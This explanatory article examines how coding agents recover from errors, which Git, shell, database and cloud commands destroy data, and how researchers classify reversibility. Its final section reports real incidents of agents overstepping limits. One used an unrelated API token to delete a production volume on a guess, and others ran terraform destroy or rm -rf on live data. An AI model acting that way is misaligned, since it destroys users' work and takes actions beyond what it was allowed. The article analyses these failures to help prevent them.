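# Do AI agents recognize irreversibility when they recover from errors?

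## How coding agents recover from errors, and what each command destroys

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by issuing commands and reading their results. Given a request such as "get the tests passing", it edits files, runs programs and reports back, often after many minutes without supervision. Agents constantly run into errors. Most ways of recovering take only time, but some delete or overwrite data, and a few of those losses are permanent. Agents now work on real files, databases and cloud accounts, so it matters whether they can tell which recoveries could permanently destroy data, and whether they act on that knowledge.

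### The agent loop

The model produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and enforces the permissions the user has set. At each step, the model receives the request and all earlier commands with their output, then writes a new command, such as one that runs the project's tests. The harness runs the command and appends the output, and this loop repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of a command. The full record of a run, including reasoning, commands and results, is called a trajectory.

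A model's information about the machine comes only from the request, the harness and the output of earlier commands. If a file appears in none of these, the model has no evidence that it exists.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document for a coding model, lists file systems, package managers and Git among coding agents' tools. Most software projects use Git to record the history of their files. By default, OpenAI's harness runs local commands in a sandbox that blocks network access and restricts file edits to the project folder. Users can approve a command to run outside the sandbox. The sandbox protects the rest of the computer, but a user's unfinished work is normally in the project folder, which the agent needs to be able to edit.

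Coding agents routinely hit errors, partly because they work by trial and error. They change some code, run the tests and use the failures to decide what to change next. Other errors come from the systems they work with. Two people may edit the same lines, leaving Git unable to combine their versions without help (a merge conflict). A server may reject a command sent to the live system because the access key is for the test system. An installation may stop halfway and break the environment (the packages and settings a program needs), so that nothing runs and the error message points to the wrong place.

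### From inspecting to rebuilding

A recovery action is any step an agent takes to return from an error or broken state to a working one. The mildest is to inspect by reading the log, listing the changed files, or comparing versions. The next is to retry, which helps when a network connection has dropped, but repeating a half-finished database write can apply it twice. Beyond that, the agent can edit the faulty lines, revert one earlier change, reset everything to a known state, or delete the project or its environment and rebuild it.

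The steps are ordered roughly by how much existing state each one replaces. Reverting one change can be entirely safe. Git's *Advanced Merging* explains that `git revert` adds a new entry to the history that cancels an old one, and the old one stays on record. But an agent can also undo its own edit by using `git checkout` to restore the last recorded version of a file. According to Git's *Reset Demystified*, this overwrites the file in the folder without checking for other changes, so any edits the user has made to it since that version are lost too.

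### The states of a file under Git

The damage from a drastic step depends on how many copies of the work exist. In a Git project, the number of copies depends on the state of each file. Git keeps its snapshots, called commits, in a hidden folder named `.git`, usually inside the project folder. The user collects the contents of the next commit in the staging area, or index.

Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* describes the states a file can be in locally. An untracked file is one that Git has never recorded. A modified file has changed since the last commit. A file is staged once the user has copied its contents to the index with `git add`, and committed once it is part of a snapshot. This section adds a fifth state, pushed, for commits that the user has also uploaded to a shared server, called the remote. If the user stages a file and then edits it again, the file is both staged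 and modified, with the older version in the index and the newer one in the folder. Uncommitted work consists of all untracked, modified and staged changes.

| State | Where a copy exists | After `git reset --hard` | After `git clean -fd` | After `rm -rf` on the project folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untracked | Working folder only | Usually remains | Gone | Gone |
| Modified | Working folder only (the new edits) | Edits gone | Remains | Gone |
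| Staged | Working folder and index | Gone from both | Remains | Gone |
| Committed | Local history | Recoverable for weeks | Remains | Gone, unless pushed |
| Pushed | Local history and remote | Remains on the remote | Remains | Remains on the remote |

`git status` lists uncommitted files by name in about a second. Without options, `git diff` shows changed lines, but only for unstaged changes to tracked files. An agent that takes an empty `git diff` to mean the folder holds nothing new can therefore be badly wrong. By default, `git status` also omits files that Git is set to ignore, which often include local passwords and settings.

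### What each command destroys

`git reset --hard` makes the index and the working folder match a chosen commit. It discards every change to tracked files since that commit and, according to Git's manual, deletes any untracked files that stand in the way of writing tracked ones. *Reset Demystified* calls it "one of the very few cases where Git will actually destroy data". Commits survive even when the reset moves the branch back past them, because Git keeps a private log of where the branch has been, called the reflog. In an example from Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a hard reset drops two commits, but the reflog still lists the later one, and creating a new branch at that point brings both back. If the reflog is missing too, `git fsck` can search the database for commits that nothing points to. Reflog entries expire by default after 90 days, or 30 for commits that no branch reaches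 any longer, according to a wiki page titled *recovery techniques*.

Uncommitted edits mostly lack this protection. `git add` does store a copy of the file's contents in Git's database, so `git fsck` may find the staged version, but without its filename. Edits that the user never staged can be recovered only from outside Git, from an editor's history or a disk backup.

`git clean -fd` deletes untracked files and, because of `-d`, untracked directories. It leaves tracked files alone, including the user's modifications to them. According to the Git manual, the command by default deletes nothing without `-f` or an interactive session, and `-n` lists what it would remove. It keeps ignored files unless someone adds `-x`. Git never had a copy of the untracked files, so the reflog can't restore them. Agents and people often run the command right after a hard reset to get a clean folder, and together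 the two commands remove nearly all uncommitted work, including new files.

`git push --force` can remove other people's commits from a shared branch. A guide from Graphite, a company that sells code-review tools, notes that a local reset doesn't change the remote until someone force-pushes. The force-push then replaces the shared branch with the local one, dropping any commits that colleagues had added in the meantime. Those commits still exist on their authors' machines and on any machine that had fetched them, so a colleague can usually push them again. They are at risk of permanent loss only if no such copy exists or if nobody notices until the copies are gone.

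The shell command `rm -rf` deletes a directory and everything in it, without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the desktop trash. GNU coreutils' *rm(1)*, the manual for the Linux version, says someone might recover some of the contents "given sufficient expertise and/or time", but that is unlikely on a busy disk. How serious the loss is depends on the path. A folder of build products can be rebuilt in a few minutes, but deleting the project folder normally also deletes `.git`, which holds the reflog, the local branches and any commits that hadn't been pushed.

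`DROP TABLE` removes a database table and all its rows. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, it also removes the table's indexes, rules, triggers and constraints, and with the `CASCADE` option any views that depend on the table, according to PostgreSQL's *DROP TABLE*. Other tables keep their rows, even if they were linked to the deleted table. PostgreSQL can cancel the command until the surrounding transaction commits. After that, the data can be recovered only from a backup or through point-in-time recovery, which replays the database's logs up to a chosen moment, according to Galaxy's *How to DROP TABLE in PostgreSQL*.

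Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, creates servers, networks and databases from a written configuration, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything that configuration manages. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* recommends it for clearing away temporary development systems and notes that people will not typically want to use it on long-lived production ones. `terraform plan -destroy` shows beforehand what would be deleted, and `-target` limits the deletion to one object and whatever depends on it. The configuration file survives, so Terraform can build the same servers again, but without the data they held.

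Whether the data survives then depends on settings at the cloud provider. For managed databases on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* lists what can remain: a final snapshot if someone requested one, earlier manual snapshots, and automated backups if someone chose to retain them. Deletion protection, on by default for databases created through the web console, blocks deletion until someone turns it off. In a forum thread titled *accidentally destroyed prod rds via mis configured terraform any chance of recovery*, a user had lost a production database with no final snapshot. One reply said that AWS support could not help and that only an older manual snapshot remained. AWS's own page, however, tells customers to contact support immediately because recovery might be possible for up to six days.

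An agent deletes a cloud storage volume, which is a virtual disk, with the same command whether or not the volume can be recovered. Under the older rule, described in AWS's *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?*, customers cannot restore a deleted volume. They can only create a new one from a snapshot, which lacks everything written since the snapshot was taken. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) describes a change made in November 2025 that lets customers recover a deleted volume intact within a set period. But according to AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?*, the bin protects nothing until the customer has created retention rules in the region concerned.

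### A failed merge on top of two hours of work

Suppose a user has spent two hours changing `billing.py` and `report.py` and has written a new file, `rates.csv`, without staging or committing any of it. The user then asks an agent to merge a colleague's branch. Git starts the merge because the colleague did not touch those files. According to Git's merge manual, it would have refused to start if the changes had overlapped or if the user had staged anything. Both branches changed the same lines of `config.py`, so Git writes both versions into that file between conflict markers and stops partway through the merge. The program no longer runs, and every test fails.

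The agent has at least four ways out. The times below are rough guesses for a small project.

| Way out | Time | Edits to `billing.py` and `report.py` | `rates.csv` | The merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve the conflict in `config.py` | Several minutes | Kept | Kept | Complete |
| `git merge --abort` | About a second | Kept | Kept | Undone, conflict still to come |
| `git reset --hard HEAD` | About a second | Gone | Kept | Undone, conflict still to come |
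| Delete the folder and download a fresh copy | Seconds to many minutes | Gone | Gone | Undone, conflict still to come |

Resolving the conflict takes the most thought. The agent has to read the common ancestor and both later versions, work out what each person wanted, edit the file, stage it and commit. It should stage only `config.py`, because `git commit -a` would include the user's half-finished edits in the merge commit.

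Aborting a merge is a quick way to back out, and it usually keeps the user's uncommitted edits. It restores the files that the merge changed and leaves alone those that differ from the index. According to the merge manual, however, an abort cannot always reconstruct changes that were uncommitted when the merge began, especially if someone has modified them since. An agent can also lose the user's edits if it runs `git add .` to mark the conflict as resolved and then aborts. The command stages those edits too, so they match the index and the abort discards them along with the merge. phoenixNAP's *How to Abort a Merge in Git* advises copying the folder elsewhere first, which takes a few seconds and removes that risk.

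The hard reset takes no longer than the abort and destroys the two hours of edits. People made this mistake long before agents did. A bug report from 2015, *TortoiseGit "Abort merge" should work like "git merge --abort"*, describes a graphical Git program whose abort option performed a hard reset and threw away uncommitted changes to an existing file. `git merge --abort` would have kept them. Starting from a fresh copy also loses `rates.csv`, ignored settings files and any commits that the user had not pushed. A University of Freiburg wiki page on Git describes a hard reset to the remote branch as equivalent to a fresh copy, except that it keeps files outside version control and may be faster on a huge project.

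### Why a reset is attractive

A reset often clears an error without the agent having to diagnose it. To repair the merge, the agent has to find out which lines conflict and why, and to repair a corrupted environment, it may have to test a dozen possible causes. Returning to a known good state removes all of them at once, including those the agent never identified, and takes about the same effort however complicated the fault is. When the state is disposable, such as a temporary test server or a folder of build products, a reset is good practice.

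Git's output also makes a hard reset look tidier than an abort. After a hard reset, Git prints one line identifying the commit the branch is now on, but doesn't list the discarded edits. In the merge example, `git status` would then show only the stray `rates.csv`, whereas after an abort it would still list two modified files. The reset doesn't resolve the merge conflict, which will return at the next attempt because the two branches still contain conflicting changes to `config.py`.

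Documentation has long offered the same shortcut. Git's user manual used to tell people stuck in a merge to run `git reset --hard HEAD`. In a change preserved in a copy of the Git source history, the developer Nguyễn Thái Ngọc Duy replaced that command with `git merge --abort`, saying it was clearer and shorter to type. The manual for `git reset` still presents `--hard` as a way to clear "the mess" after a failed merge, and the warning that it discards local changes appears only in the next example. Language models learn from public text like this, which may partly explain the habit, though the manuals alone can't establish that.

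Ambiguous command names add to the risk. CLI Agent Spec's *Side Effects & Destructive Operations*, a guideline for designers of command-line tools, notes that `reset` could mean restoring a setting or wiping a database, and that many tools offer neither a warning nor a dry run. OpenAI raises the same concern about user requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch", which can mean `rm -rf` or a hard reset. The company also observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the run. A reset in that situation would erase the user's edits along with the error.

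## What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if the people and tools available cannot restore the affected state to exactly what it was before. A forensic laboratory might recover a file that `rm -rf` deleted, but the deletion is irreversible for a user who has only a laptop and little time. Classical AI planning, the study of how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal, uses a looser test. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an action as reversible under this test if some sequence of further actions leads back to the initial state. The test does not specify who could carry out that sequence or whether they still have the means.

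The definition must also specify which state has to be restored, because if elapsed time counted, every action would be irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a theory of how agents can adapt when users change their minds mid-task, treats time and processed text as unrecoverable and excludes them from the state that an agent might have to restore.

### Irreversible does not mean destructive

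A destructive action deletes or overwrites existing data or state. An action's severity is how much harm it does, and its scope is how many files, systems or people it affects. An action is unauthorized if the user has not permitted it. An action can be irreversible, destructive, severe, broad in scope or unauthorized without being any of the others.

| What the agent does | The one property present | Why the others are absent |
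|---|---|---|
| Emails one customer, as asked, that a parcel has shipped | Irreversible | The email deletes nothing, does no harm and has one reader |
| Deletes one committed file, as asked | Destructive | Git can restore the file, and little depends on it |
| Adds a firewall rule, as asked, that cuts one bedside heart monitor off from the nurses' station | Severe | The rule affects one device and overwrites nothing, and removing it restores the connection |
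| Adds an internal label to 10,000 support tickets, as asked | Broad in scope | The agent can remove the label again, and it harms nobody |
| Creates an empty file in a folder that the user had told it to leave alone | Unauthorized | Deleting the file puts the folder back as it was |

In practice the properties often coincide, and some reversible actions become irreversible over time. Removing the firewall rule does no harm until a patient's heart stops and no alarm sounds, and restoring the rule can't undo that harm. Permission doesn't make an action reversible. A user who asks an agent to drop an old database table has authorized a permanent loss, and may well want it.

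### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements that an action must meet before anyone can call it exactly restorable.

First, an action can be reversed only if a full record of the prior state exists, either in a version history the actor can reach or in a copy made before the action. Edits that a user never staged have no such record.

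Second, the actor must already be able to restore the old state without another person's help. For example, an agent might be able to read every previous value of a customer's credit limit in an audit log, but it cannot restore any of them if it is unable to change the limit.

Third, an action is reversible only if no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an agent publishes someone's home address on a website and removes it an hour later, the page is restored, but readers may have kept the address.

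The requirement about writing the state back is stricter than the definition above, which counts an administrator who can restore a database among the people available. Waghmare and Sufi classify losses that need such help separately. This distinction is useful for an agent because it may lack information about whether the administrator exists or will answer.

### Restoration and compensation

If nobody can restore the prior state, a later action may still offset the effect. This is called compensation, and a refund is the usual example. The customer gets the money back, but both the payment and the refund stay on record, and the customer went without the money in the meantime.

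Compensation can fail in several ways. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel, which exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Compensation can also introduce a new error. If the connection drops before the agent learns whether a payment went through, an immediate refund may return money that nobody paid. Finally, compensation can reverse only the agent's own actions, so withdrawing an offer does not undo what a supplier has already done in response.

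An agent also needs a rule for tools it knows nothing about. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that looks for a compensating action for each tool call when a task fails. If the system finds none, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This seems backwards, because a tool may lack a compensating action precisely because nothing can offset its effects. Waghmare and Sufi make the opposite assumption and treat an unknown call as irreversible.

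Under the strict definition, an action is irreversible if the agent can't restore the previous state, even if it can compensate for the action. Most classification schemes use the word only for actions that the agent can neither reverse in this way nor acceptably compensate for.

### Five classes, R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. They applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The examples below come from their registry, and several involve SQLite, a small database system.

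| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a SQLite database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Making a Git commit, which a soft reset cancels without touching the files | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table, which the agent can drop again | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
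| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing Git's staging area, which may hold a different version from the one in the folder | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Changing rows in a SQLite database without saving the old values | Never act without explicit authorization |

A call's worst effect determines its class. Sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards. A notification that accompanies some other change doesn't raise the class, though Waghmare and Sufi concede that distinguishing the two cases requires clearer guidance. An operator may lower a call to R1 by saving the prior state first, but only after confirming that the copy exists.

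By these labels, 333 of the 536 tools change nothing, and 115 of the remaining 203 are R4. The labels are drafts, and they describe what tools could do, so they don't measure how often agents cause irreversible losses.

### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Their "idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have a follow-up, such as canceling a ticket for a fee, that leaves an acceptable state. Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. These classes correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4. None corresponds to R3, so the scheme does not distinguish a loss that an administrator could repair from one that nobody could.

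An idempotent operation can still be irreversible. In computing, an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent, as Trofimov and Novikov point out, but it may be impossible to undo.

Zhai and colleagues then describe a whole task by its reversibility ratio:

ρ = (available tools that are idempotent or reversible) ÷ (all available tools)

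An agent with eight tools, six of which either change nothing or make exactly undoable changes, has a ratio ρ of 0.75. The user can calculate this before the agent starts, but it doesn't account for how often the agent calls each tool. The agent might use the other two tools ten times or never. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions with an unavoidable cost of undoing. This holds only if the agent uses its riskier tools at least in proportion to their number, which the definition does not guarantee. The ratio is of very little use for a coding agent, because one shell tool can both list a folder and delete it.

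Their central claim is sounder and follows directly from the definitions. Once an agent has done something that conflicts with what the user now wants, better planning cannot remove the work of compensating for it. If compensation is impossible, the agent cannot fully meet the new request.

The experiments provide limited support for the ratio. Zhai and colleagues ran the model DeepSeek-V3 1,008 times on three simulated tasks: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Partway through each run, the simulated user changed the request in a way that contradicted something the agent had already done. One method rolled back to the first conflicting action and continued from there. The upper bound for comparison was a version of the agent that knew about the change from the start. A separate instance of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5. When every tool was idempotent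 or reversible, rolling back came within 0.19 points of the upper bound. The gap grew to 0.77 points at a ratio of 0.75, but shrank to 0.68 at 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.25.

Agents therefore did worse without full reversibility, but they did not keep getting worse as the ratio fell. This may be partly because each run contained only one change of mind, about one action. The tools were also simulated, so no real booking or payment was at stake.

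### What tool labels leave out

An agent often knows a tool only by its name, its description and a few labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach four hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside systems. No hint covers whether anyone can undo the tool's changes. The MCP documentation contrasts destructive updates with "additive" ones, so a developer can honestly label an email tool non-destructive because it only adds a message, even though no one can take back an email once the recipient has read it. A tool that overwrites a file is destructive even if the folder keeps every earlier version.

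Many tools have no hints, and the Model Context Protocol treats these tools as destructive by default. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 1,626 of 2,766 tools had none. In a larger census of 98,291 tools, Trofimov and Novikov found that only 3.1% carried a meaningful "destructive" label. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that hints may also be false, since an untrustworthy server can label a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July revision of the standard, lists no change to the hints.

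To measure what the hints miss, Waghmare and Sufi translated them into their own classes. They classed read-only tools as R0, other tools that reach outside systems as R4, and the rest as R1 if non-destructive or R3 if destructive. No combination of hints produced R2, because none of them covers compensation. The researchers could compare the hint-based class with the registry's for 481 of the 536 tools, and the two differed for 118. The hint-based class was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33. If agents asked for approval at R2 and above, using the hints instead of the registry would remove the approval step for 20 tools and add it for 41.

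Neither set of labels has been established as correct. Waghmare and Sufi drafted and audited the registry with AI assistance. Their classification software applied its rules as written in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks did not test whether the rules were right. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools from across the five classes and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

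The review was not independent. Sufi is a coauthor, and 139 of the 148 ratings came from approving an AI's proposals in batches. Waghmare and Sufi had planned a study with three raters but did not carry it out. They say the match rate of about 51% measures neither accuracy nor independent agreement. The AI was plainly wrong at least once, when it rated a browser search tool as R0 and missed an option that writes the output to a file.

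Sufi's ratings agreed with the registry on only one of the 31 tools it lists as exactly restorable. Many of the disagreements were about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could reverse it. A tool's name and description often don't make either point clear.

### When an undo doesn't undo

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo procedures on small test files, Git projects and databases. In the file tests, an agent made a mistaken edit, and in some cases a second person then changed the file. They compared three procedures: restoring the whole saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and merging the versions to remove only that edit. They repeated each case with four variants of the file.

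| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague changed another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Stopped, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague changed the same line | Colleague's work erased | Stopped, colleague's work kept | Stopped, colleague's work kept |

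All four variants gave the same result in every case. Restoring a snapshot is itself destructive and can cause irreversible loss. An agent should therefore restore only the part of the state that it changed, and a byte-for-byte match with the old file can be the wrong goal. The same thing happened in SQLite, where dropping a table that the agent had created returned the database to its exact starting state but erased a row that someone had added in the meantime.

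In the Git tests, whether a soft reset fully undid a commit depended on the state of the repository. In an ordinary project, it did. When the commit had concluded a pending merge, the reset restored the branch position, the staging area and the files, but not the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. A new commit made at that point would be an ordinary one, with no record that the two branches had been joined. If a colleague had committed after the agent, resetting by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

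Whether a call can be reversed may depend on whether the old data was saved first. In Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite case, the tool committed its update before returning, so a `ROLLBACK` command could not cancel it. They could restore the row only with a saved copy of the old values.

These tests covered six tools in 16 situations, each with two variants. Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to probe particular claims, so the results show that such failures happen but not how common they are. The tests included no outside observers and no cases of two people writing at the same moment.

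Whether anyone has seen the result of an action matters most for messages. Deleting a message that someone has already read restores the mailbox, but the reader still knows what it said. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly notes that reverting a local file does not retract a software release, and recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as by the command. An unread message that the sender can still withdraw may be reversible, but senders often can't tell who has seen a preview or received a copy. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes an interface for supervising agents, requires the rollback screen to mark the effects that the system cannot automatically offset, so that users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

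A backup helps only if it survives the action. At the software company PocketOS, backups were stored on the same volume as the data, so one command could delete both. An agent that checks only whether daily backups are switched on may wrongly conclude that it can safely delete such a volume. Similarly, deleting a project folder can also delete Git's reflog, which is normally stored inside it.

Other recoveries, such as those from the reflog or a cloud provider's recycle bin, have a deadline, so an action can become irreversible without anyone issuing another command. In practice, recovery depends on whether someone notices the mistake in time. People notice a broken website within minutes, but they may not miss an archive they open once a year until long after a 30-day recovery window has closed.

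### Why an agent has to look

The same command can therefore be restorable in one place and irreversible in another. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, so it loses nothing in a folder that has none. Waghmare and Sufi found similar differences when they closed browser tabs containing unsaved drafts. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost drafts in a rich-text editor, while a page that saved every keystroke locally recovered its draft in all three. The results show that "close tab" doesn't belong to a single class, but they don't show which browser is safer because the browsers ran under different settings.

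A command's arguments only partly show whether its effects can be undone. A database query that begins with `SELECT` normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. The arguments also don't show where the backups are or whether a colleague has edited the file since yesterday. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering hints that could change from one call to the next. For now, an agent has to investigate the environment before acting to find out whether it can undo a step.

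| Question | In a Git project | For a cloud database |
|---|---|---|
| Does a full copy of the current state exist? | List uncommitted and ignored files | List the snapshots and their dates |
| Will the copy survive the action? | Check that the remote has the commits | Find out where the backups are and whether deletion removes them |
| Can the agent or the user write it back? | Confirm access to the remote | Check the permission to restore |
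| Has anyone else changed or seen the state? | Fetch the remote branch and compare | Look for recent writes and connected programs |
| How long will recovery remain possible? | Check when reflog entries expire | Read the retention period |

Most of these checks take seconds and don't interrupt anyone. Asking the user about every doubtful call is much more disruptive. Waghmare and Sufi examined 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly on office and customer-service tasks, and counted the calls that would have required approval under their policy. The 1,209 harmless runs would have required 1,904 approvals, or more than one for every five calls. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt.

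A much cruder rule, based on whether a call reads or writes, would have interrupted users 1,895 times, so the finer classes did not reduce interruptions. They did help in runs where an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and their policy would have paused at all 29, compared with 18 for the cruder rule. The whole improvement came from treating web visits as a possible data leak.

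Relying on MCP's hints would also produce many prompts. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired 25 applications that run agents with tools that an automated search had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be. Users would face a prompt in 32.5% of those pairs by default, and in 82.6% if the applications asked about every tool not labeled as safe. Even the higher figure may be too low, because human checkers found that the study had counted some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

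An agent that investigates before acting should need to ask less often, but the replay of recorded runs did not test this. Waghmare and Sufi did simulate saving a copy before certain private file edits, which removed only one of the 1,904 prompts because very few calls qualified. Coding agents edit private files constantly, so saving copies might remove far more of their prompts. Some doubts will remain after every check, such as who has read a message, and it is then safer to treat the action as irreversible and ask.

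## Cases in which agents destroyed data while fixing a problem

Since July 2025, coding agents have deleted live databases, home directories and working files in several cases that users, cloud providers and model developers have described publicly. The table lists six of these cases in which someone recorded both what the agent was trying to do and what it deleted. In most of them, a few seconds' check would probably have revealed the danger.

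| Case | What the agent was doing | Main mechanism | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an app during a freeze on changes | Pressing on past an obstacle | The user restored it |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Removing duplicate cloud resources | Cleaning up after its own mistake | AWS restored it after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Fixing a login problem in a test system | A guess about scope | The cloud provider restored it after about two days |
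| Home directories, July 2026 | Clearing temporary files | Wrong target | At least one user had backups |
| Three virtual machines at OpenAI, reported July 2026 | Deleting machines at a user's request | Pressing on past an obstacle | Some uncommitted work may be lost |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Rebuilding a test environment | Wrong target | The Git history was unrecoverable |

The mechanisms overlap, and some cases involve two of them.

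### PocketOS: a guess about scope

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, an agent was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system that customers don't use. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted before anyone knew whether the lost production data could be recovered.

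The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning the login details in use were not the ones the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID. Nine seconds later, the live production database that customers depended on had been deleted.

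When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The request, as Crane published it, contains an ID but doesn't mention an environment, so the agent would have had to look up what the volume held to check its guess.

Crane reported that the backups on the same volume were also lost. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

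Railway recovered the database, and the customer was running again with everything in place, according to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps a second set of "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer asks for them. Deleting the volume had also hidden the ordinary backups, so they looked unavailable. Tom's Hardware reported that Crane had confirmed the recovery, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that it took two days.

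By the definition used here, the deletion was not irreversible. It fell into Waghmare and Sufi's class R3, which covers losses that only a person or an outside process can repair. Neither Crane nor the agent could have known that day that the data was recoverable. Railway's staff seem to have been unsure too, since after 30 hours they still had not told Crane whether they could recover it.

Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control of the account. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that a token made for managing domain names could immediately delete a production volume. Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, and Railway has since added that delay to the API.

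A person had made nearly the same mistake eleven days earlier. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The user deleted one of them with `volumeDelete`, but it was the one with the production data. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The PocketOS recovery suggests that customers could not undo such a deletion but that Railway perhaps could.

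### DataTalks.Club: cleaning up after a mistake

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by its founder Alexey Grigorev, describes how Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the course platform on February 26, 2026. Terraform's state file was central to the incident. It records which real servers and databases Terraform has created, and without it Terraform operates as if nothing exists yet.

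1. Grigorev wanted to put a new website on AWS. Claude advised keeping it separate from the course platform, but Grigorev added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. Grigorev was using a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore planned to build everything from scratch, and Claude began to apply the plan. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed.
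3. Grigorev told Claude to work out which resources were new and delete only those, one at a time, using AWS's command-line tool.
4. Meanwhile Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop and pointed it out to Claude for comparison. Claude unpacked it over the current state file, and Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude could not finish the deletions this way. It announced that it would run `terraform destroy` instead, because removing Terraform's resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev let it proceed.

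The reasoning in the last step would have been sound an hour earlier, when the state file listed only the duplicates and `terraform destroy` would have removed nothing else. Once Claude had replaced the file, the same command covered the live database, the network and the servers. Claude had unpacked the new file itself, so the evidence was in its trajectory, and `terraform plan -destroy` would have listed the production database by name.

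The command deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, along with the automated snapshots. One table held 1,943,200 rows. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from the customer's side, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev had to buy a higher level of support to get that help, which added about 10% to the monthly bill.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev added details that shift some of the responsibility. Claude was running in a mode that skips permission prompts. Grigorev had told it that production was off limits and that it should show a list before deleting anything. He also said that the destroy command had seemed sensible and that Claude was not to blame. The two accounts quote Claude's proposal quite differently, so neither can be treated as a transcript, but both give the same order of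 events and convenience as the stated reason. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but the swapped state file exposed the live database.

### Home directories and junctions: wrong targets

According to *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, the investor Matt Shumer was using GPT-5.6 Sol for a cleanup task in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on July 10, 2026, the day after OpenAI released the model. A subagent, which the main agent had started to do part of the job, ran `rm -rf` on his home directory and deleted most of the files on his Mac before he stopped it.

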